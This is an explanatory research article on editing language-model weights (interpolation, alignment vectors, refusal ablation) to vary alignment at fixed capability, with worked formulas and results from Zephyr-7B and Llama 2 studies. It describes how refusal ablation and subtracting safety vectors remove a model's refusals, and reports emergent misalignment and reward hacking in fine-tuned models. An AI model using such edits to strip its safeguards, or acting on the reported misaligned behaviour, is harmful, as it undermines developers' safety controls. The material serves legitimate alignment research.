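# Weight interpolation, alignment vectors and refusal ablation as ways to vary a model's alignment at fixed capability

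## Why researchers want to vary alignment without varying capability

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Weight interpolation, alignment vectors and refusal ablation edit those weights directly instead of training the model again. Such an edit can make a chat model more or less willing to refuse harmful requests, ideally without changing its knowledge or reasoning. Researchers would then have several versions of one model that differ in alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour fits what developers and users want) but not in capability, which is rarely true of released models.

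Researchers can use such versions to study emergent misalignment, which is broad misaligned behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and got malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists praise for Nazis, factual lies and dangerous medical advice among the results. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add the condition that the change must be a real change in behaviour and not a loss of competence.

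### The confounding problem

Models differ widely in susceptibility, meaning how much misalignment a fixed course of further training adds. If a strong chat model is more susceptible than a weak one, the cause could be its greater capability, which may let it generalise further from the same bad examples, or its alignment training, which may have left behaviour that further training easily undoes. Comparing two released models cannot separate these explanations, because chat models that score higher on benchmarks have usually also had more alignment training, or a different kind.

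Published comparisons have trouble separating the effects of alignment from those of capability. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The gap in alignment between the two copies grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models). Models that started out more aligned also lost more alignment in the insecure-code training (a correlation of −0.60), even after controlling for size. Size and starting alignment may not be two separate causes, however. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge in an appendix that the size trend may come from the two largest models or from differences between model families. They also acknowledge that starting alignment was a poor predictor of the gap between the insecure and secure copies (−0.15), so highly aligned models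 may simply lose more alignment under any fine-tuning.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and scored their susceptibility from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst rate possible). They found no clear relation to size. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3-32B 0.197, while the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored lowest at 0.079 and 0.001. The newer models' alignment training or greater capability could explain their low scores, but so could their architecture and data, which also differ from the rest. Qwen3.8-27B's score may simply reflect the training method. The researchers trained small add-on matrices rather than the full weights, and in this model those matrices reached attention in only 16 of 64 layers.

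A base model and its chat version make a closer comparison, since they share a size and an architecture. Schreiber and Goldstein tested a few such pairs, with differing results. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed an average gap of 3.74 points on a ten-point alignment scale, against 1.82 for its base. With Qwen3-30B, the base model showed the larger gap in both runs, though only one of those gaps was statistically significant. Such pairs can also differ in capability. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared base and instruct versions in eight model families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B and two small Llama 3.2 models, the instruct version scored 5 to 9 points higher. In Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models, the score hardly changed or fell by less than 2 points.

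### From base model to chat model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The model learns the format of a conversation, including the markers that separate the user's turn from its own, and learns to respond to an instruction instead of continuing it.

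In preference training, the model learns from judgements, made by people or another model, about which of two answers is better. Some developers train a separate reward model on these judgements and then optimise the chat model against it. Others train the chat model directly on the judgements, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers often mix its data into the two earlier stages instead of running it as a separate stage, which makes it hard to remove afterwards. To get a version of GPT-4o without it, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had to filter safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data and then train the model to answer every query. Editing the weights appeals to researchers largely because few people outside the company that built a model can repeat its post-training without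 the safety data.

### Three edits to the weights

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Weight interpolation takes a weighted average of two models, weight by weight:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_chat

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the chat model, and λ = 0.5 gives the point halfway between them. Values above 1 extrapolate past the chat model in the same direction.

An alignment vector is a difference between two models. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum*, define it as the weights of an aligned model minus those of the same model before alignment, τ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned. One then adds a multiple of it to a model:

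θ_new = θ + λτ

Interpolation is a special case of the vector form, θ + λτ. If θ is the base model and τ is θ_chat − θ_base, then θ + λτ equals (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_chat, the formula above. The vector form is more general because the experimenter chooses which two models to subtract. A chat-minus-base vector contains every change post-training made to the weights, including any that raised test scores. Subtracting a version of the chat model without safety training, instead of the base model, should leave only the changes made by safety training. People call this difference a safety vector.

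The coefficient can also be negative. Shahriar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to prefer expert answers to medical questions, then subtracted 1.2 times the resulting vector from the original model. The edited model rated an evasive reply as the most likely one for 84% of test questions, up from none. (What they were "aligning" was the level of expertise in the answers, a long way from safety.)

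Refusal ablation starts from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at many places in the network, kept the difference that best controlled refusal, and scaled it to length 1. Call this refusal direction r̂. The edit is

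W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Here W is any weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The product r̂ᵀW gives the amount that each column of W writes along the refusal direction r̂, and the formula subtracts that amount. Once every such matrix has been edited this way, the model can no longer write along r̂. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) puts a coefficient in front of the subtracted term, which makes the removal partial.

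For example, if two weights are (1, 2) in the base model and (2, 1) in the chat model, then τ = (1, −1). If a chat model without safety training would have had (1.8, 1.6), the safety vector is (0.2, −0.6). If the two weights also form one column of W and r̂ = (0.8, −0.6), the chat model's column has a component of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 along the refusal direction, so ablation subtracts 1 × r̂ from the column.

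| Edit | Calculation | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 × (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| The same, in vector form | (1, 2) + 0.5 × (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Extrapolation, λ = 1.5 | (1, 2) + 1.5 × (1, −1) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Chat model minus half the safety vector | (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0.2, −0.6) | (1.9, 1.3) |
| Refusal ablation of the chat model | (2, 1) − 1 × (0.8, −0.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |

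Every point on the line from base to chat has weights that add up to 3. The weights in the last two rows add up to 3.2 and 2.8, so no value of λ gives them. The edits can all lower refusal, but they result in different models.

### Where the idea came from

Neural networks are highly non-linear, so averaging the weights of two good ones may well produce a useless model. Researchers usually test for this by measuring the loss, or prediction error, at points along the line between the two models' weights. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) defines a loss barrier as a stretch of that line where the loss is higher than at the worse endpoint. Two models with no significant barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, a concept the paper credits to Frankle and colleagues (2020).

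A shared starting point matters most when averaging models' weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, built on a finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained network reach the same low-error region. They averaged 72 fine-tuned versions of an image model. The average scored 79.97% on the ImageNet test, close to the best single version's 80.38%, and it beat that version on five altered test sets (51.45% against 47.83%). Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found that the same holds for models tuned with reinforcement learning towards different rewards, and noted that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

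In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) edited models by adding and subtracting task vectors rather than averaging weights. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the pretrained one, and an alignment vector is one kind of task vector. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on encyclopaedia text. A random vector of the same size changed neither number. A study of alignment at fixed capability needs this design, with one measure that should change and another that should not, although predicting such text is a limited test of capability.

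Interpolation has mostly worked well for chat models, with exceptions. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) tuned pairs of Llama 2 7B models towards opposite styles, such as polite and impolite. The style changed smoothly between the two ends, and the trend continued beyond them to coefficients of about −1 and 2, after which the text became incoherent. Wang found no barrier between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B the loss rose by about 2.7 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), a large rise given that the endpoints of the other four models differed by less than 0.1 nats. The loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats between the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and its code and mathematics offshoots, which had undergone a long second round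 of pretraining, so common ancestry is evidently not enough to prevent a barrier. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp barrier even between two models that differ only in the method of fine-tuning, though its measure penalises models for longer solutions.

### What "alignment" and "capability" can mean

"Alignment" can mean refusing harmful requests, following instructions, or having good dispositions, meaning that the model doesn't tend to deceive or harm people unprompted. A model can refuse harmful requests without having good dispositions, and vice versa. After Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it still refused 98.1% of harmful requests but scored only 77.0% on their test of dispositions. A copy trained on secure code refused 99.0% and scored 90.4%. The GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues built without safety training was not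 broadly malicious. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. So an edit that stops a model from refusing does not necessarily give it bad dispositions, and a harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) is weak evidence about its dispositions.

Instruction following could count as either alignment or capability. Teaching it is a main purpose of post-training, but Domingues and colleagues use a test of it, IFEval, as one of their three measures of capability, alongside science questions and school mathematics. If instruction following counts as capability, moving from a chat model towards its base model changes capability almost by definition.

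A model may score badly on a capability test even though it has the relevant knowledge, because the prompt format does not suit it. Base models are prone to this, since many tests are written for models that answer questions. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote their alignment test as unfinished sentences, which both base and chat models can complete. They cite work in which trivial changes of format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. A drop in score as the weights move from chat to base might reflect lost knowledge or only an unfamiliar format.

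Capability can also mean speed of learning, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grows as the loss on the harmful training data falls. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment until later. So two versions of a model with identical benchmark scores could differ in misalignment after the same number of training steps just because one learns faster.

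For every edited model, an experimenter therefore has to ask whether the intermediate model is meaningful and whether capability stays fixed in the sense the experiment depends on. A halfway model might be a moderately cautious assistant, or it might refuse firmly under one phrasing and ramble under another, and the experimenter can't tell which from a smooth loss curve on encyclopaedia text. The experimenter also has to measure capability at every value of λ, because the endpoints themselves can differ by several points on MMLU.

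## Zephyr-7B: between the supervised and the preference-trained model

Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from Mistral-7B in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning produced a model that already answers questions in a chat format. Preference training with DPO then produced the final model. This second step used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had marked the better one. Hugging Face published the weights from both steps, so anyone can mix them.

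The line between Zephyr's two models therefore covers only the preference-training part of post-training. Theory predicts that a model on this line should roughly match the one Hugging Face would have got by repeating the preference training with a stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised model.

### The optimum of preference training

Preference training balances reward against distance. Write r(x, y) for the reward that answer y earns on prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model, here the supervised one. For each prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

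E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers is from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that the model barely changes if β is too high, but may learn to earn reward in ways that spoil its answers, known as reward hacking, if β is too low.

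The problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is π = π_β. Ideal preference training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

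Now change the penalty from β to β/λ. Each answer's factor becomes exp(λr/β), which is the old factor raised to the power λ. The old factor equals Z π_β/π_ref, so

π_β/λ ∝ π_ref (π_β/π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) π_β^λ

The subscript on the left is the new penalty, β/λ. The power of Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. The reward has also dropped out, so the formula requires only the two trained models. Setting λ = 0.5 corresponds to doubling the penalty, and λ = 2 to halving it. At λ = 0 the penalty is infinite and the result is the supervised model.

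The derivation still applies to DPO, although DPO uses no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that a DPO-trained model defines an implicit reward, equal to β log(π_β/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, because rescaling would require a sum over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues therefore mix one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. For each next token, a model outputs a list of scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. Multiplying powers of probabilities is the same as adding multiples of logits, so the mixture for the next token is

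softmax[(1 − λ) h_ref + λ h_β]

where h_ref and h_β are the two models' logits. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment. It is only an approximation to the mixture over whole answers, since rescaling at each token takes no account of where a word will lead.

### A refusal between 0.05 and 0.95

Suppose the first token of a reply determines whether the model refuses, and the supervised model refuses a certain request with probability 0.05 and the preference-trained model with probability 0.95. Their odds of refusal are then 1 to 19 and 19 to 1, which differ by a factor of 361. The mixture multiplies the supervised model's odds by 361^λ. At λ = 0.25 that factor is 4.36, so the odds of refusal are 0.23 and the probability is 0.19.

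| λ | Refusal, mixed logits | Refusal, averaged probabilities | Most probable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Comply |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.275 | Comply |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.725 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| 1.5 | 0.997 | 1.4 (impossible) | Refuse |

Averaging the two models' probabilities amounts to picking one of them at random for each reply. Mixing their logits instead produces an S-shaped curve, with most of the change in the middle, and still gives valid probabilities above λ = 1.

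The last column shows the results of greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token. The output jumps at λ = 0.5 even though the probabilities change smoothly. An experimenter who tested only this request with greedy decoding would conclude that alignment switches on suddenly.

Other requests would switch at different values of λ. If the two models refuse a request with probabilities 0.2 and 0.95, the mixture's refusal probability passes one half at λ = 0.32. With probabilities 0.01 and 0.8, it does so at λ = 0.77. A harmful-compliance rate averaged over hundreds of requests can therefore change gradually even if the response to each request switches abruptly. Distinguishing gradual change on each request from many abrupt switches requires sampling several replies per request or recording the probabilities.

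### Why averaged weights approximate mixed logits

Mixing logits means running two networks side by side, which doubles decoding time and memory. It is also awkward for a study of susceptibility, where the experimenter needs the intermediate model to be a single network that can be trained further. Averaging the weights produces a single network, but the derivation above was about probabilities, so extending it to weights requires a further argument.

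Take a single logit h as a function of the weights, and let τ be the preference-trained weights minus the supervised ones. Expanding around the supervised weights gives

h(θ_ref + λτ) ≈ h(θ_ref) + λ g·τ + ½ λ² τᵀHτ

where g is the gradient of the logit and H is its matrix of second derivatives. With λ = 1 this is the logit of the preference-trained model. Mixing the two models' logits therefore gives h(θ_ref) + λ g·τ + ½ λ τᵀHτ. The first two terms are identical, and the difference between averaging weights and mixing logits is

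−½ λ(1 − λ) τᵀHτ

plus smaller terms. This is zero at both ends and largest, between them, at λ = 0.5, where it is one eighth of τᵀHτ. Outside the interval it changes sign and grows quickly. At λ = 1.5 it is three times as large as at the midpoint, and at λ = 2 eight times.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves a version of this for any number of models, with an error proportional to the square of the distance between the models and their average. Doubling the distance should thus roughly quadruple the error, and the approximation fails when training has moved the weights far or when the logits curve sharply between the two models. Wortsman and colleagues saw something like this in image models. Models fine-tuned at a high learning rate lay far from the starting weights, and their averaging procedure often left them out because including them made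 the average worse.

Preference training usually makes small changes, since the penalty and a low learning rate both keep the weights near their starting point. Some evidence suggests that the straight-line picture is accurate for these small changes. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that each layer's features in a weight-averaged model approximate the average of the separate models' features, though its test of averaging used small image models. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined language models during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a representative layer, the second-order part of the change in output was negligible next to the first-order part. Neither paper tested DPO, so the approximation still needs to be checked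 for Zephyr.

### Checking the mixture against retrained models

Liu and colleagues first worked with models small enough to retrain many times. In an artificial task, they rewarded a summarising model only for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. At each λ, the mixture and a model retrained with the matching penalty earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. Summary quality fell in both as the penalty weakened, so the mixture also reproduced the reward hacking.

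They then trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1 and tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, compared the summaries for 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates, even well above λ = 1. They differed more in how often they gave the higher average probability per token to the summary that people preferred, and this gap widened as λ rose. The mixture looks like a good substitute for retraining between the two models, but a less reliable one beyond them.

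For Zephyr, Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and scored each mixture on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10. The score was near its maximum at λ = 1 and still close to it at λ = 0.5. Following Rame and colleagues, they also tried averaging the weights instead of the logits. This worked but performed somewhat worse, so the second-order error is evidently not negligible here.

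The sweep suggested that doubling the penalty would reduce conversational performance only slightly and might preserve more of the supervised model's mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Zephyr again with β = 0.2. The scores below include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
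|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | not given | 61.42 | 36.47 | 43.58 |
| Released model, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 61.07 | 12.74 | 57.45 |
| Retrained model, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 61.79 | 30.02 | 54.72 |

The conversation score stayed close to the original, as expected from the sweep. The difference of 0.14 is too small to interpret, since *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 7.02 for the same released model. The mathematics score is more striking, but it was measured on the retrained model. Liu and colleagues did not report GSM8K for the mixture at λ = 0.5 or for the averaged weights, so the recovery of mathematics remains an untested prediction for those models.

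Whether capability stays fixed in this table depends on the benchmark. The three models score within 0.8 points of each other on MMLU, but preference training lowered the GSM8K score by almost 24 points.

The evidence on refusal is much thinner. Liu and colleagues asked the mixtures how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the reply gave steps, and at λ = 1/6 it included a disclaimer against criminal activity but still gave a general overview. At λ = 1 the reply warned against the idea, and at λ = 10 the warning had begun to lose coherence. These replies are consistent with a graded change in alignment, but they come from a single request, and Liu and colleagues did not measure a harmful-compliance rate across values of λ.

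### Extrapolating past the trained model

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the weights instead of interpolating them. They reasoned that if mixing the supervised and the preference-trained model gives a model in between, the preference-trained model might itself lie between the supervised model and a better one. Their method, ExPO, extends the line past the preference-trained model by a step α, to λ = 1 + α.

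Their justification is again a first-order argument: a small further step improves alignment if alignment was still rising in that direction when training stopped. This is plausible because the KL penalty is designed to keep training short of the highest reward. Taking Zephyr from λ = 1 to λ = 1.1 should have roughly the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.09.

Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO on 12 open models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, using a separate reward model to choose α between 0.1 and 0.5. All 12 improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4. The largest gain in plain win rate was 10.1 points, for InternLM2-20B. But the judge tends to favour long answers, and after correction for length the same model gained only 2.4 points. Across the 12 models, corrected gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. On MT-Bench the gains ranged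 from 0.02 to 0.66 points, and most were smaller than the 0.35-point difference between the two measurements of Zephyr.

The released Zephyr (the beta version) gained little. Its best step was only 0.1, which raised its corrected win rate from 13.2% to 14.0%. This agrees with the sweep by Liu and colleagues, in which λ = 1 was already close to the best value.

This small step also raised Zephyr's GSM8K score from 11.4 to 27.3, and a step of 0.3 raised an earlier version's score from 14.0 to 28.3. These gains are hard to explain if preference training had simply damaged the model's mathematical skill, because moving further in the same direction should then have lowered the score. A more likely explanation is that the score depends heavily on how the model sets out its answer, which a small change in the weights can alter. Extrapolation does not always raise the score, however, and Llama-3-8B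 lost 7.7 points on the same test. An experimenter who wants to keep capability fixed should therefore read the wrong answers before concluding that an edited model has forgotten something.

Extrapolation also magnifies whatever else the model learned in training. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can score higher partly by writing longer answers. Zheng and colleagues found that a model they had trained on 40% of the data began to write much longer answers after a very small extrapolation step, with no lasting rise in reward. Training with a higher learning rate or for more epochs had a similar effect. An alignment vector taken from such a model partly encodes answer length.

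The method needs a model and a second model trained directly from it. Zheng and colleagues saw no benefit from extrapolating between two separately trained chat models, and extrapolating from base to instruct weights made the model worse. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) criticizes ExPO for following a single direction when training could have taken several. It instead extrapolates during supervised fine-tuning, reports that this produces better models, and then merges them. Other researchers have extrapolated safety training alone, which raises separate questions about refusal.

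Reinforcement learning on checkable problems shows the same rise and fall. Wang, Liu and colleagues extrapolated weights from the first 300 training steps of a reasoning model. Its score on a mathematics competition improved until the extrapolation reached the equivalent of about step 900 (λ = 3), then declined. They attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the distance extrapolated. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses ExPO as a baseline for predicting later training from early checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

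### Adjustable alignment strength in one model

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tried to make alignment adjustable within a single model. They copied the model's first layer, set the copy so that it initially changed nothing, and placed it before the original layers. They then applied DPO to that layer alone. At run time the input passes through the network both with and without the new layer, and λ controls the mix of the two sets of logits. Because they had done the supervised training themselves on public data, the model with the new layer and the model without it again differ only in preference training.

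They measured capability at each setting, so this is a more useful test of the fixed-capability assumption than the Zephyr sweep. Arena-Hard in the table is a win rate on difficult user requests, judged by another language model.

| λ | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 8.3 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 30.5 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
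| 1 | 24.4 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 29.8 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 69.3 | 65.5 |

All of these scores come from greedy decoding, but they still change gradually, as expected of averages over many prompts. The same method and preference data had quite different side effects on the two models, which are similar in size. The assumption of fixed capability holds fairly well for Llama up to λ = 1, but it fails for Qwen on mathematics, where the score drops steadily by almost 17 points over the whole range. Qwen's MMLU score falls by only 2 points.

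Qwen also got worse at the second turn of a conversation. Its MT-Bench score for second turns rose from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 7.53 at λ = 0.5, then fell to 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute this to the preference data, which contain only single-turn conversations. A comparison in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that explanation. Decoding-time realignment at λ = 2 between the supervised Qwen and a version with DPO applied to every layer scored 8.28 on second turns, above the 7.80 of the DPO model itself. The preference data were the same, so training only one layer probably caused much of the decline. It may also have caused the loss in mathematics, but neither paper gives a GSM8K score for the fully trained version.

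On Arena-Hard, extrapolating to λ = 2 raised the fully trained Qwen2.5-7B's score from 45.5 to 58.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 15.6 to 9.9. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* does not explain the difference.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues also turned a logit mixture into ordinary weights by distillation, training the reference model to imitate the mixture's output probabilities. Their reference was a small reasoning model, and the "aligned" model was a version that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and less long-winded. After 200 training steps at λ = 0.5, the new model had all of the accuracy gain on one mathematics competition (38.3%, against 30.0% for the reference and 37.5% for the aligned model) and about 70% of the gain on a broader set of problems, but only about half of the reduction in length. So a model halfway along in λ need not be halfway along in any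 particular behaviour, and two behaviours changed by the same training can move at different rates.

Mixing slow and fast styles of reasoning changed the amount of reasoning mostly around λ = 0.5, much like the S-shaped curve in the refusal example. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the idea to image generation. It applies the same mixture at each step of a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise, and reports the most stable results for λ between 0 and 1.

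### A stronger penalty is not the same as less alignment data

According to the derivation, if both models meet the theory's assumptions, a mixture at λ = 0.5 is the model that training with the same reward and twice the penalty would have produced. In practice, the trained model is only near its optimum, mixing token by token adds a second error, and averaging weights adds a third. Comparisons with retrained models suggest that the first two errors are tolerable for λ below 1. For averaged weights, the only evidence from Zephyr is a conversation score, which is somewhat reduced.

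Such a model differs from one that has had half as much alignment training. A stronger penalty scales down everything the model learned by the same proportion in log-odds, whereas training on fewer examples changes what the model learns. If the supervised model refuses each of two kinds of harmful request with probability 0.05, and the fully trained model refuses each with probability 0.95, the mixture at λ = 0.5 refuses each kind half the time. A model trained on data about only one kind might refuse that kind 95% of the time and rarely refuse the other. The two models have the same average refusal rate, but there is no reason to expect them to respond alike to further training on bad examples.

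Zheng and colleagues trained Zephyr's supervised model on different shares of UltraFeedback, then looked for the best extrapolation from each resulting model. The win rates are corrected for length, and the supervised model's rate before this training was 8.7%.

| Share of preference data | Win rate as trained | Best λ | Win rate at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 26 | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% |
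| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% |

The amount of training data affects the direction in which the model moves as well as how far it moves. If it affected only the distance, all five models would lie on one line, and extrapolating from each would lead to about the same best model, but the best win rates range from 14.7% to 21.3%. Very small samples seem to give too noisy a direction, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% of the data had picked up the preference for length. The tests used only a few values of λ for each model, so the exact ranking may not mean much, but the spread is too wide for a single line.

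Stopping training early is a closer match to interpolation, at least in some kinds of training. Wang, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's path over time during reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The fit typically explained about 80% of the variation, so an early checkpoint should lie fairly near the line between start and finish. For supervised fine-tuning it explained only about 40%, and they did not test DPO.

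The theory is also less informative about other pairs of models than the formula suggests. Any two language models define an implicit reward, the log of the ratio between their probabilities, so one can always call their mixture the optimum for some reward and some penalty. For a base model and its chat version, that reward would include everything from the chat format to the refusals. No developer ever trained on it, and there would be no second training run to compare the mixture with. Zephyr has such a run, which is the main reason to trust its intermediate models more than those on a longer line.

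Models along Zephyr's line differ in how closely they follow GPT-4's preferences between answers, which concern helpfulness and honesty at least as much as harm. Anyone using these models to study emergent misalignment would have to measure refusals and dispositions at each λ before calling one version more aligned than another. They could also train intermediate versions directly, by repeating DPO with β = 0.2 or β = 0.4, and check whether the weight-averaged models respond to harmful fine-tuning in the same way as the trained ones.

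## Llama 2 7B: refusal of harmful requests between base and chat weights

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured compliance with harmful requests along the line from the weights of Meta's Llama 2 7B to those of Llama 2 7B Chat. Because this line runs from a base model to its chat version, it covers everything post-training changed, including the conversation format, unlike Zephyr's line.

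### One line, two prompt formats

Peng and colleagues interpolated the weights in 20 steps and gave each resulting model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 plainly harmful instructions. A program searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals and counted any reply without one as compliance. They chose this method for its speed, citing a user study in which it flagged harmful content about as well as GPT-4. They used greedy decoding, so each model gave one fixed reply per request, and one changed reply moved the harmful-compliance rate by 1.25 percentage points.

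Llama 2 Chat was trained on conversations in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers around each turn. The template also includes a system prompt, an opening instruction that here tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". The base model was not trained on this template, so Peng and colleagues tested every point on the line from base to chat weights twice, once with the template and once with the bare request as text to continue.

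In both formats the chat model complied far less than the base model. With the chat template, interpolated models with weights close to the chat model's refused as reliably as the chat model itself. This surprised Peng and colleagues because a few harmful training examples can undo a chat model's refusals, which might suggest that any change to the weights makes the model less safe.

All the models in the flat region get the same score on this test, so they can't serve as different levels of alignment unless a finer measure separates them.

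### Refusals that the base model only copied

The base model's harmful-compliance rate fell below 100% when it was prompted with the chat template, which made it look more aligned than it was. Peng and colleagues explain that the model was repeating the system prompt, and the detector counted the repeated words as a refusal.

Some of its refusals may have been real, though. *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. One of the three was Llama 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT. It refused about half the requests without any system prompt, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. In a test described in the comments, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests with a minimal template and 100% with the system prompt of the chat model Vicuna.

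Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B itself in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. According to *ICLR 2025 Outstanding Paper*, a summary of their work, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a different set of requests. The other replies could be refusals or answers too poor to do harm. A keyword detector can't distinguish a reply that copies the prompt from a real refusal, so someone has to read a sample of the replies.

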